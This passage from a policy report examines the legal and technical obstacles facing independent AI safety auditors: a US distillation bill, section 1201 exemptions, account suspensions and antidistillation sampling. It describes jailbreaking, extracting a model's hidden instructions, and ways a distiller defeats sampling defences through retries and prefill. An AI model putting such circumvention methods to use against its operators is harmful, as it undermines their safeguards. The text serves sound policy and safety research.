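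The last change would have Congress explicitly distinguish fraudulent extraction from the government training around usage restrictions in a model it has bought or licensed. Maldonado already considers the two quite different. The Defense Department wants AI models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military uses, and Maldonado cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98% of operationally relevant military queries, so the department has a reason to train around those restrictions.

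Supporters of the bill have reasons to want a broad definition. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that distillation lets China get around the export controls on chips, since a company that copies an American model's abilities needs less computing power to develop its own model. Hansen argues that slowing China down would give American companies more time to make their models safe. If those are the aims, whether the distiller lied to get an account matters little. A law that covered only account fraud would also be easy to evade, because a laboratory could pay real customers to collect answers under their own names.

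The reliance on terms of service can also be defended. Distillation is an ordinary technique, so a law against it must separate permitted from forbidden cases, and the owner's permission is an obvious way to do that. Trespass law is similar, in that the landowner's permission determines whether a walk across a field is lawful. The sanctions are also discretionary, so officials could ignore harmless breaches.

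Maldonado has the better argument on the whole. Someone who ignores a landowner's refusal can be sued for damages but isn't put on a government blacklist, and discretion is little help to a researcher who needs to know in advance whether a project is allowed. Congress could address the real problem of paid customers by also covering anyone who knowingly uses other people's accounts to get around a ban. The requirement to publish evidence would improve the bill even from its supporters' point of view. Kratsios accused Moonshot without explaining how the government knew, and China could easily dismiss a list compiled in the same way.

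Checking for account fraud would not distinguish every auditor from a distiller, though. If the Dutch group posed as teenagers to test how a model treats minors and then trained its detector on the answers, it might meet even Maldonado's narrower definition. The group would then also need the protection for research, and Maldonado doesn't say how an official would tell legitimate security testing from a rival's false claim to be doing it.

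The simplest fix would be to delete the test that makes any foreign extractor an entity of concern. The bill would still cover laboratories in China and Russia and the companies they control, but not the Dutch university. But it would also no longer cover a distiller in a friendly country, such as a French competitor of OpenAI. OpenAI could sue that company in a French court, whereas it can't realistically sue DeepSeek in a Chinese one.

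## Why did security researchers win an exemption that AI researchers were refused?

Section 1201 bans bypassing digital locks but includes a procedure for exempting legitimate uses. Security researchers have used this procedure to win an exemption for testing the software in devices they own. AI researchers were refused a similar exemption in 2024, mainly because the Copyright Office thought that section 1201 didn't stop their work. That interpretation favours the researchers, but courts don't have to follow it.

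### How the rulemaking works

When Congress was drafting section 1201 in 1998, a House committee worried that a flat ban on bypassing digital locks would also prevent lawful uses of the works behind them. Congress therefore let the Librarian of Congress suspend the ban for particular uses for three years at a time. Anyone can petition for an exemption. The Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office, gathers comments for and against it, holds hearings and consults the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The Register then makes a recommendation, which the Librarian usually follows. In 2024 the Librarian adopted the entire recommendation, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

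The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions, whereas the 2024 round produced more than two dozen. Petitioners have to show that four things are more likely than not:

- The exemption would cover at least some copyrighted works.
- The planned use doesn't infringe copyright, for example because it is fair use.
- The ban in section 1201 is what causes the petitioners' problem.
- The ban is harming lawful uses now, or will do so in the next three years.

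The U.S. Copyright Office applies these tests strictly. It recognises no "rule of doubt" in favour of a use that might be lawful, and it requires evidence of real harm, not inconvenience or speculation. The Register also weighs how the ban affects research and teaching against how an exemption would affect the market for the works.

An exemption covers only the act of bypassing an access control. Congress gave the Librarian no power to exempt people who make or supply bypassing tools, or to release anyone from a contract or another statute. A researcher with an exemption can decrypt the software in her own car, but if she gives other people her decryption program, the manufacturer can still sue her under section 1201. Even if she keeps the program to herself, the manufacturer can sue her for breaking a software licence, and the anti-hacking statute still applies to her.

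### Security research before 2015

Congress wrote a permanent exception for security testing into section 1201(j), but few independent researchers could rely on it. The tester needs permission from the owner or operator of the computer and must not break any other law. A court also has to consider whether the tester used the results solely to improve that owner's security or shared them directly with the developer. These conditions suit a consultant hired to test a bank's network much better than an academic who may want to warn everyone who uses a product.

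Section 1201 had already delayed the publication of research. In 2000 a music industry group invited the public to try to remove experimental watermarks from songs. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues succeeded, but an industry lawyer warned them that publishing their results could bring legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. They withdrew their paper from a conference in April 2001, went to court, and presented it at another conference that August.

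In 2005 J. Alex Halderman, then Felten's student, found that copy-protection software on Sony BMG's music CDs opened security holes in customers' computers. He delayed publication for several weeks while he consulted lawyers, and people kept playing the discs in the meantime. In 2006 the Librarian granted an exemption for testing such CDs, and in 2010 a similar one for computer games. Neither exemption covered testing a car or a pacemaker.

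### The exemption of 2015 and its later versions

Before the 2015 round, Felten, Halderman, the Johns Hopkins University cryptographer Matthew Green and other academics asked for a general exemption. They told the Office that fear of section 1201 was keeping researchers away from software that people's safety depended on. Car makers and medical device companies objected that published flaws would help attackers.

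The Office accepted that section 1201 was hindering legitimate research and that the permanent exceptions didn't solve the problem. The researchers could show fairly easily how the law stood in their way. They owned the device, but the manufacturer had encrypted its software or locked it with a password, and they couldn't examine the software without bypassing that protection. The exemption removed a legal obstacle, and the manufacturer had no practical way to take the device back.

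The Librarian granted the exemption but delayed most of it by a year, until October 2016, because federal agencies responsible for cars and medical devices had raised safety concerns. Later rulemaking rounds removed several of its limits.

| Version | What researchers could test | What happened if they broke another law |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Consumer devices, voting machines, motor vehicles, and medical implants not used for patient care | They also lost the exemption |
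| 2018 | Any device they had lawfully acquired, or any computer system with its owner's or operator's permission | They also lost the exemption |
| 2021 | The same as in 2018 | They kept the exemption but could still be liable under the other law |

The 2021 change was important because, until then, a researcher who breached the anti-hacking statute could also face a claim under section 1201 for the same test, with separate damages. The Justice Department's computer crime section had supported a wider exemption in 2018, which made it harder for opponents to argue that one would help criminals.

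Researchers may still bypass the lock only to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, and must work in an environment designed to avoid harm. They must use the results primarily to make the devices or their users safer, and must not help anyone infringe copyright. They must also have lawfully acquired the device or have the operator's permission. This last condition is the hardest for an AI auditor to meet, because a hosted model runs on its owner's computers.

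### The challenge in *Green v. Department of Justice*

Green also challenged section 1201 itself. In 2016 he and Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, sued the government, arguing that the ban violated the constitutional right to free speech. Green wanted to publish a book on getting around security systems, with example code. Huang wanted to sell a device for decrypting and editing digital video. They also argued that the rulemaking was an unconstitutional licensing system, because researchers needed an official's permission before they could study locked works and write about them.

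Green and Huang lost in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In 2022 the court refused to block enforcement of section 1201 while the case continued. The government had conceded that the section didn't forbid Green's book, so he didn't need an injunction. The court thought Huang was unlikely to win because the law regulated what his device did, not what he wanted to express. In August 2024 the court also rejected the broader attack on the statute and the rulemaking. Green and Huang had not shown that the ban's unconstitutional applications, if it had any, were substantial compared with its lawful ones.

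The government's concession was useful to Green, but a company whose lock he described could still bring a civil suit and argue for a broader reading of the law. Two months after the second ruling, the Copyright Office gave AI researchers much the same answer, which also left companies free to sue.

### What the AI researchers asked for

Jonathan Weiss filed the AI petition in 2023. He asked for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models solely to research their biases, such as those about race and gender. He didn't propose any wording for the rule and took no part in the hearings, so other organisations developed most of the case.

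The main supporter was the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group whose founders included Google. HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to report security flaws, and OpenPolicy, a policy firm, also filed in support. They thought "bias" was too narrow, because researchers also test whether models produce sexual images, infringing copies or impersonations of real people. At first they asked for an exemption covering "alignment" research. A group of academics including Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre preferred "trustworthiness", a broader and more common term, and the council adopted it.

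The supporters explained that the existing security exemption might not protect this work. If a researcher manipulates a model into discriminating against Black tenants, for example, the fault she has found is serious but not clearly a security flaw.

Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to the Office about the value of such research. NTIA went further and recommended an exemption.

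The opponents were ACT, a trade association for app developers; two bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs; and Joint Creators II, a coalition from the film and music industries. ACT feared damage to all software markets. The encryption bodies pointed out that manufacturers were putting AI into televisions and disc players, so a researcher could use the exemption to break the protection on films. Joint Creators II argued that the petitioners had not identified any lock they needed to bypass. It also said that the petitioners' real obstacle was the terms of service, and that the Office couldn't release them from those terms.

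### Why the Office refused

The Office considered only hosted AI services, which removed the threat to films. The supporters hadn't shown any problem with AI on devices that researchers owned or with models they could download. One of their sources said researchers concentrated on Meta's downloadable models because nobody could close their accounts.

It also found a serious flaw in the proposed wording. Like the security exemption, the supporters' draft required either a lawfully acquired device or permission from the system's owner or operator. A researcher testing ChatGPT without OpenAI's permission has neither, so the draft wouldn't have covered the people its supporters wanted to protect. The Office therefore went on to consider research without permission.

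The Office agreed with the petition on some points. It accepted "trustworthiness" as a single category because researchers used much the same methods whatever fault they were looking for. One study it cited tested 13 kinds of forbidden request, from hate speech to financial advice. The Office also found that, if the research involved any infringement, all four fair use factors would favour the researchers. They wanted information about a model's faults, they dealt mostly with functional code, they had little need to copy it, and their papers didn't compete with the models.

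The petition failed because the Office did not find that section 1201 caused the obstacles AI researchers faced. An AI company can suspend an account, change a model during a study or withhold information about which model is responding, whether or not section 1201 exists. The Office also thought that opening new accounts, working around rate limits and jailbreaking models probably weren't circumvention. An exemption would therefore have permitted things the statute probably didn't forbid, and companies could still have shut researchers out.

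The supporters' own evidence fitted this reasoning. One research team left Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, out of its main study partly because repeated jailbreak attempts got the team's accounts suspended. But the team didn't say that it would have evaded the suspensions if section 1201 had allowed doing so. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether its image generator reproduced scenes from films. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, and the Office saw no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him with a section 1201 claim. Longpre and colleagues conceded in a paper that legal protection alone wouldn't prevent account suspensions.

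The Office didn't require evidence of lawsuits or threatening letters, but it noted that nobody had described a specific project that section 1201 had stopped. It also worried that an exemption could imply that anyone outside it was breaking the law. For example, a journalist who jailbroke a chatbot for a story might seem to be an offender because she wasn't doing "good-faith trustworthiness research".

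### NTIA's disagreement

NTIA (2024) agreed with the Office about new accounts and rate limits but not about every jailbreak. It thought that a researcher circumvents a technical measure by using a jailbreak to get hidden instructions that the developer trained the model not to reveal. The Office replied that jailbreaks of the kind the supporters had described were unlikely to count as circumvention.

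NTIA has the better argument about the hidden instructions, whose wording may be protected by copyright. The Office's main point about safety filters is that an almost unlimited variety of prompts gets past them. That is true of prompts asking for ordinary answers, but not of prompts asking for a particular text that the developer has tried to keep hidden.

NTIA also gave more weight to researchers' statements that section 1201 deterred them, even though they risked losing their accounts too. It pointed out that breaking a user agreement may carry a smaller penalty than violating section 1201. An independent auditor who sent Claude 200,000 queries could owe $4,000 for breaking the agreement but $40 million under section 1201, if a court counted every query separately. Removing the larger risk could persuade some auditors to go ahead, even if the contract still worried them.

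This is a good answer to the claim that terms of service make an exemption pointless, but it doesn't address the Office's main finding, that section 1201 probably didn't apply. The supporters had also offered only general statements about deterrence. Researchers who abandon a project rarely publish an account of it, so evidence of deterrence is hard to collect. Still, security researchers could point to Felten's withdrawn paper and Halderman's delayed warning, while the AI researchers had no equally clear example.

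As a fallback, NTIA asked the Office to read the existing security exemption as covering at least some AI trustworthiness research, arguing that a biased or infringing output can itself be a security flaw. The Office declined because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption and the evidence might not have justified it. That reading would also have done little for the researchers, who still had neither a device of their own nor the operator's permission.

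### Was the refusal a partial win?

Supporters called the result a partial win because the Office had put in writing that common methods of testing AI probably don't violate section 1201. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, said the research fell outside the section and the refusal wasn't a policy judgement. An auditor who receives a threatening letter can quote the Office's reasoning in reply, and a university's lawyers can cite it when they approve a project.

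In one respect the reasoning is more useful than the exemption would have been. Conduct outside section 1201 needs no exemption, which would have expired after three years and protected only people who met its conditions. The reasoning also helps a researcher who shares a jailbreaking script, because a script that doesn't defeat an access control isn't an illegal circumvention tool. No exemption could have protected her from the ban on such tools.

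But an exemption would have given researchers a firm defence against a claim of circumvention, while the Office's reading of the statute is only an opinion about what courts would decide. Judges interpret the statute for themselves, and a few have already read it more broadly, including the New York judge in Reddit's suit against SerpApi.

An exemption for good-faith trustworthiness research would also have covered the university audit group in the running example, but not the rival company. The Office's reading of section 1201 protects both, but if a judge read the section more broadly to stop the rival, the group would have no exemption to protect it.

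The biggest gap concerns hidden instructions. Suppose the group jailbreaks a health app to check its instructions to the model about side effects. This is probably lawful under section 1201 on the Office's view, but on NTIA's view it is circumvention, and the group has no exemption for it. The security exemption would help only if the group had permission and was looking for a security flaw.

Permission can also be complicated, because one company may own a model while another runs the service built on it, as HackerOne pointed out. If a model's owner invited outsiders to look for bias but the company running a health app built on the model refused, the owner's invitation wouldn't clearly give the outsiders permission to test the app.

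### The 2027 cycle

The U.S. Copyright Office began the next round on 9 June 2026 and set 24 August as the deadline for petitions. Its *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) includes a request to renew the exemption for good-faith security research. Since 2018 the Office has used a short procedure to renew exemptions unchanged if nobody raises meaningful opposition.

On 28 October, the U.S. Copyright Office published its proposals in *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). It had reviewed 43 renewal petitions, and the Register intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. That exemption drew meaningful opposition, so its supporters have to prove their case again. Security researchers will therefore probably keep their exemption until October 2030.

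The Office grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, including medical device repair. Its summary of the cycle names only Class 8, on repairing software, and doesn't indicate whether any class concerns AI research. If one does, its supporters have until 7 December 2026 to file their evidence, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. If none does, AI researchers have missed the deadline for new petitions, and on the usual schedule they couldn't get an exemption before October 2030.

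Politics could also affect later rounds. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 6028, which would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office and make the Register a presidential appointee confirmed by the Senate. Mullin (2026), writing before the Senate had acted on the bill, argues in *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul* that this would make the Office much more political. The Register's recommendation usually decides whether an exemption succeeds, so a president could influence these decisions through the choice of Register.

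A new petition on AI would have somewhat better evidence than the last one. In 2024 the Copyright Office saw no sign that the owners of hosted AI services had used section 1201 to deter this kind of research. OpenEvidence has since used it against Pathway, though Pathway was a competitor, not a safety researcher. Petitioners would still need to describe an audit that somebody cancelled or cut back because of section 1201.

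They would also have to answer the Register's concerns about research on other people's servers. She noted that earlier exemptions covered works and devices that people had lawfully acquired or could lawfully access. She said she would have to consider the risk of abuse, the cost to AI companies of answering large numbers of queries, and the effect on free or cheap services.

A narrower request would meet most of these concerns. Researchers could request an exemption for recovering a model's hidden instructions, through an account they are entitled to use, to investigate a suspected fault. They could identify the copyrighted text and the measure that protects it, and cite NTIA's view that getting past that measure is circumvention. If they used a paid account, they would also pay for their queries. Such an exemption would help the audit group investigate the health app, but the app's maker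 could still close the group's account or sue the group for breach of contract.

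## How do legal risk and secrecy affect independent safety research?

AI companies have suspended outside researchers' accounts and withheld information that audits need. No company is publicly known to have sued an independent safety researcher for testing its model, and no prosecutor is publicly known to have charged one. But security researchers, who have worked under the same laws for decades, report dropping projects and keeping quiet about flaws even though companies rarely sue them. Distillation adds a newer problem, because much of what helps an auditor understand a model also helps a rival copy it.

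The university audit group in the running example could face four obstacles:

- fear that the model's owner will sue or that a prosecutor will bring charges
- loss of the account it needs for the audit
- terms that forbid its tests or limit what it can publish
- missing information, such as the model's full reasoning trace

Removing one obstacle to safety research can leave others in place. A company's promise not to sue does not restore a researcher's lost account. In 2024, the Copyright Office refused an exemption from section 1201 partly because companies could suspend researchers whether or not that section applied.

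### Fear of a lawsuit

Most measurements of how legal risk affects research come from people who look for security flaws in ordinary software and devices. One of the most detailed surveys is *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017), by Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues. They invited 1,369 people from security mailing lists and got usable answers from 110. Nearly half (49%) had feared legal action over their research, and about a quarter of all respondents had changed or abandoned a project because of that fear. Although 22% had received a legal threat, only two people had been defendants in court.

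Two of these 110 researchers had faced lawsuits, but that count leaves out anyone who dropped a project to avoid being sued or backed down after a company's threatening letter. One respondent had kept quiet about a vulnerability for ten years. The survey may still exaggerate the problem, because only 8% of the people invited completed it, and those with a bad experience had more reason to reply.

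A newer survey, *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), found more threats. It covered 90 security researchers and 22 journalists between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the researchers, 52% had received a legal threat, but 63% of all respondents who had received one did not retract or change their work. Fear of threats had affected the work of 44% of all respondents, but that figure includes fear of criminals, some of whom had threatened violence. The survey spread through social media and its organisers' own websites, so the results don't show that threats have become more common since 2017.

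Fear of legal action may affect what researchers publish more than what they test. In a 2016 survey of 414 researchers, described in NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor, but 92% generally did coordinate with vendors before publishing a flaw. The report concluded that this fear "is not a barrier per se" but may change how researchers disclose what they find, as quoted in Threatpost's *Bug Hunters Prefer Communication Over Compensation*.

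Interviews help explain why a letter alone can stop research. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents, along with eight professionals who support researchers in legal trouble. Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, their summary of the study, that the researchers named contract law most often as a source of risk, ahead of the anti-hacking statute and section 1201. Threats disrupted people's work and cost them money even when the legal basis was doubtful and nobody followed through. One researcher told the interviewers, "I just bowed and pulled the talk", according to *Above the Parapets*, a blog post by the research advocacy project disclose.io.

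Park and Thomas chose people who had already dealt with legal risk, so the interviews can't show how common these experiences are. They still give the audit group reason for caution, because some universities had defended their staff well but others had not. One participant pointed out that a university's lawyers "are there to protect the university". Researchers who hired their own lawyers mostly had good experiences, and one lawyer said that appearing on a client's behalf was often enough to make a company drop its threat.

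Some researchers aren't afraid of legal action because they haven't thought about the law. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) observes that many academics ignore legal risk or assume that their university's ethics board has dealt with it. They may continue their projects as a result, but they are unprepared if they receive a letter threatening legal action.

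There is less evidence about AI researchers. *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers, 2024) reports that more than 350 AI researchers and professionals signed an open letter saying that independent researchers feared legal risks. Signing the letter shows concern, but it doesn't show that anyone cancelled a project. The lack of lawsuits is equally hard to interpret, since AI companies may be tolerating research they could challenge.

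OpenAI has come fairly close to using the law against people who tested its model. When the New York Times sued it for copyright infringement, OpenAI moved to dismiss the case and alleged that the newspaper's research into the model amounted to hacking. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites this as a sign that the legal risk is real. But OpenAI was defending itself against a newspaper that wanted evidence for a lawsuit, so its argument is a poor guide to how it would treat a university that wanted to measure harmful answers.

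### Losing an account

There is direct evidence that AI companies have suspended researchers. Longpre and 22 co-authors compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere in early 2024. They knew of suspensions during public-interest research at four of these companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney suspended researchers most often, while OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Longpre and colleagues gave no total and withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so the paper can't be used to estimate how likely a suspension is.

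The paper describes only one case openly, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author who tested Midjourney's image generator. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly, without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions and had trouble opening new accounts because Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses. The company then changed its terms to warn that if users' copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Southen still finished his study, but the suspensions made it more expensive.

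Other researchers have done less than they planned. The Hacking Policy Council and the academics quoted a jailbreaking study whose team kept one experiment small because of rate limits and the risk of suspension. This is better evidence than a general statement of fear because the team named specific obstacles and their effect on the research.

Suspensions may also influence what people choose to study. Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers had a reason to test milder attacks instead of dangerous ones, and text instead of images. Most of the work the co-authors knew of concerned OpenAI's models or Meta's downloadable ones. These observations came from informal discussions among the co-authors and their colleagues. The co-authors acknowledged that the discussions left out people who had never started because they were afraid or had no access, so they could understate the problem.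 They could also overstate it, because the participants wanted stronger protection for researchers and may have remembered the bad cases best.

A suspension halfway through would be worse for the audit group than losing half its data, because the owner might update the model before restoring the account. The group then couldn't safely combine the first 100,000 answers with the second 100,000. It might also have no way to appeal. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. If the group came back under another name after a clear ban, it could violate the anti-hacking statute.

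### Terms that forbid the tests

To test whether a safety filter works, an auditor has to try to get past it, which many companies' terms forbid. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection and Midjourney all banned jailbreaks and other ways around safety measures. From 15 January 2026, the social network X also banned prompts intended to override safety controls (PiunikaWeb, 2025), which can easily include those used in an honest safety test.

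The rules also differ between companies. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026) compared the November 2025 terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They found large differences in how strict and how specific the restrictions were, and particular complications for security research, computational social science and psychology. To compare models from all five companies, the audit group would have to read five contracts, and it might have to leave out the most restrictive company or use a milder test on every model.

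Even an unenforced ban can matter, because it gives the company a reason to close an account whenever it chooses. It also affects honest people most. One of Park and Thomas's participants pointed out that a ban in the terms of service won't stop real adversaries.

Researchers can reduce their legal risk by asking a company for permission to test its product, but the company may restrict what they publish. In an experiment by Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, four established security researchers asked 75 consumer technology companies for permission to test a product. Excluding unclear cases, academics received permission from 13 of 33 companies and independent researchers from 2 of 20. Four companies wanted editorial control over the published report, and two required a confidentiality agreement. Some researchers had refused to take part because they feared retribution from companies that they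 worked with or that funded them.

Those companies made products such as printers, tablets and smart home devices, and AI companies may behave differently. There is little evidence that AI companies' ordinary terms ban the publication of test results. The audit group is more likely to face such a ban if it asks for special access.

### Why companies reveal less

Trade-secret law gives a company some reason to hide information from auditors, because it protects a secret only if the owner took reasonable measures to keep it. If a company showed every customer its model's full reasoning traces, it could hardly claim later that the traces were secret. But it could show them to a few auditors under a confidentiality agreement and still sue anyone who stole them. The law therefore favours private access for a few auditors over open access.

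Fear of distillation would push companies towards secrecy even without trade-secret law. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) write in *Antidistillation Sampling* that distillation gives companies an incentive to summarise reasoning traces and hide the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token. Many companies have restricted access to these probabilities since Carlini's team used them to extract part of OpenAI's models.

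Companies have taken other measures too. OpenAI and Anthropic both summarise reasoning traces, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). Starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic also removed prefill, a feature that let customers write the first words of the model's answer. In March 2026, leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, showed that Anthropic's servers could secretly add descriptions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions, which would contaminate the data a distiller collected.

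Companies may have reasons besides preventing distillation for each of these measures. Libon and colleagues note that summaries also reduce delays, and a company might remove prefill because prefill makes jailbreaking easier. An auditor loses the same information whatever the reason.

### How antidistillation sampling works

Savani's team proposed antidistillation sampling, which would let a company keep showing its model's reasoning while making that reasoning poor training material for other models. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each at random according to the probabilities it calculates. Antidistillation sampling shifts those probabilities slightly towards tokens that would harm a model trained on them.

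Call the original model the teacher and the distiller's model the student. If the teacher gives the next token x a probability p(x), the company selects x with a probability proportional to

exp[ log p(x) / τ + λΔ(x) ]

Here τ is the temperature, a standard setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Δ(x) estimates how much training on x would harm a student model, and λ sets how much weight the company gives to that harm. If λ is zero, the model behaves normally.

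The company doesn't know what student the distiller will use, so it calculates Δ(x) with a small stand-in, called the proxy:

1. It measures the proxy's errors on a task, such as maths problems, and finds the change in the proxy's weights that would increase those errors fastest.
2. It makes a second copy of the proxy and moves its weights a tiny distance, ε, in that direction. The second copy is now slightly worse at maths.
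3. For each possible token, it subtracts the log probability in the original proxy from the log probability in the worse copy, and divides by ε. The result is Δ(x).

Δ(x) is positive when the worse copy is more likely than the original to choose a token. Training on that token pushes a student slightly towards being bad at maths. The method needs fairly little extra compute because the company runs only two copies of a small model alongside the teacher.

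Savani and colleagues tested the method on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the proxy a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In one comparison, the teacher still answered 70% of the problems correctly, but training on its traces left the student worse at maths than before. Raising the teacher's sampling temperature did the same damage only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. The proxy and the student came from different model families, so the method doesn't depend on guessing the distiller's exact model. But all three models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

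### Why a defence needs a stated attacker

The original test assumed that the distiller asked each question once and trained on whatever answer came back. Libon and colleagues repeated it in June 2026 with the same models and 5,231 GSM8K problems, but let the distiller try harder. They focused on settings that kept the teacher's accuracy at 70% or above.

First they deleted the repetitive passages that the defence tended to produce. This needed no extra queries and was enough to make the student better than it had been before distillation at every setting in that range. Next they let the distiller ask again when an answer was wrong. With twice as many queries as problems, the student recovered almost all of its lost accuracy at the three weakest settings. Finally they used prefill to make every answer begin with "First". That added about five percentage points, and with enough queries it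 almost cancelled the defence across the whole range.

Libon and colleagues conclude that nobody can say whether making a model's answers less accurate works as a defence without specifying how many queries the distiller can make, how many different prompts it has, and which API features it can use. A company that ignores this may believe it is protected when it isn't. They tested only one defence on one kind of problem, so they haven't shown that every defence fails. The problem of retries is hard to avoid, though, because less accurate answers also make honest customers ask again, so a company can't easily forbid the retries that help a distiller.

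A defence that damages a model's answers may spoil an audit even if a determined distiller can undo it. The distiller is a rival company that wants good answers, so it can discard the damaged ones and ask again. An auditor wants to know what the model normally does. If it deleted strange passages or repeated questions until the answers looked right, it would remove the faults it was trying to count.

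### What each measure costs an auditor

Rare faults become much more expensive to measure when an API stops returning token probabilities. Suppose a model responds to a harmful prompt with an answer beginning "Sure" once in 1,000 tries and otherwise refuses. If the API returned the probability of each possible first word, researchers could read that rate from a single reply. Without those probabilities, they would have to count harmful answers across about 100,000 replies to the same prompt to estimate the rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value. At two cents each, the replies would cost $2,000, and the repeated queries would make the researchers look more like someone distilling the model. Using probabilities this way works only when the first few words reveal what kind of answer will follow, as they often do in refusals.

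Rate limits make this slower. At 1,000 prompts a day, the group would need 100 days to send 100,000. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that rate limits can stop evaluators from getting statistically significant results.

Summarised reasoning traces make failures harder to interpret. If a model doesn't explain how to make a weapon, it may lack the knowledge or be withholding it. Charnock and colleagues explain that a full trace can help an evaluator tell which, and can also reveal dangerous reasoning behind a harmless answer. A summary might leave out this evidence.

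The effect of altered answers on research depends on who receives them. If the company alters everyone's answers, the group still measures the product that customers use, though it can't tell which faults come from the model and which from the defence. If the company alters answers only for suspicious accounts, as the US security agencies suggested, the group's results could be wrong about the answers other users get. Fake tools cause a similar problem. A group testing whether a model misuses its tools could record an attempt to use one that doesn't exist.

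Losing prefill matters least. Auditors use it to test whether a model will continue a harmful answer that someone else has begun, but the API no longer poses that risk if no customer can use prefill.

For a well-known university, identity checks mean little more than lost time, but they can exclude researchers who rely on anonymity. Some people who told Doe and Whittaker they had never been threatened said they avoided trouble by staying anonymous or publishing under their organisation's name. Several respondents in the 2017 survey had released findings anonymously because they feared legal action. A passport check would remove that protection. It would also prevent the audit group from posing as teenagers, and would let the company recognise the group and give it unusually careful answers.

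### False alarms

Companies detect distillation mainly by looking for large volume, repetitive prompts and coordinated accounts, all of which audits share. H.R. 8283 would let officials infer a foreign customer's purpose from the same signs. Even an accurate detector can block many auditors, because distillers are rare.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 10,000 heavy users, made up of 50 distillers, 200 auditors and 9,750 ordinary customers. Its detector catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary customers. Audits look more like distillation than ordinary use does, so assume it flags 30% of the auditors. If it flagged only 1% of them, it would block just two.

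| Group | Number | Share flagged | Accounts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillers | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Auditors | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Ordinary customers | 9,750 | 1% | about 98 |

The company blocks about 203 users, and only 45 of them (22%) are distillers. It blocks more auditors than distillers, even though its detector is three times as likely to flag a distiller.

The company could set the detector to flag fewer users. If it then flagged half of the distillers, 5% of the auditors and 0.1% of the ordinary customers, it would block 10 auditors instead of 60 but miss 25 distillers instead of 5. A company that loses sales to distillers has little commercial reason to make that change, since auditors spend little and sometimes publish embarrassing results. It has a reason to stop blocking ordinary customers, but it could do that without helping auditors, whose queries look different from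 those of ordinary customers.

Staff could also check each flagged account before blocking it, and 203 accounts would be manageable. Such a check would help the audit group if it had registered openly and could show its research plan, but much less if it had used several accounts under invented names to avoid special treatment.

There are no public figures on how many auditors companies have blocked as suspected distillers, or on how often the companies' detectors are wrong. The suspensions that Longpre and colleagues described took place before the distillation disputes of 2026 and mostly concerned other rules.

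### Is the remaining access good enough?

AI companies can point out that they already let outsiders test their models, sometimes in more depth than ordinary customers can. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would work close to its risk teams, using company hardware, office space and internal tools. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, reports that six METR staff had joined the arrangement. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance. METR can state publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

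This answers part of the complaint about secrecy, and METR will probably learn things that no outsider could discover with 200,000 prompts. But Anthropic chose METR and, as Neely notes, still decides what falls into the redaction categories. Other invited testers have had much less access. Charnock and colleagues report that the safety organisation Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Invitations also tend to concern the dangers that companies and governments worry about most, such as weapons and cyberattacks. A group that wants to study whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women may never be invited.

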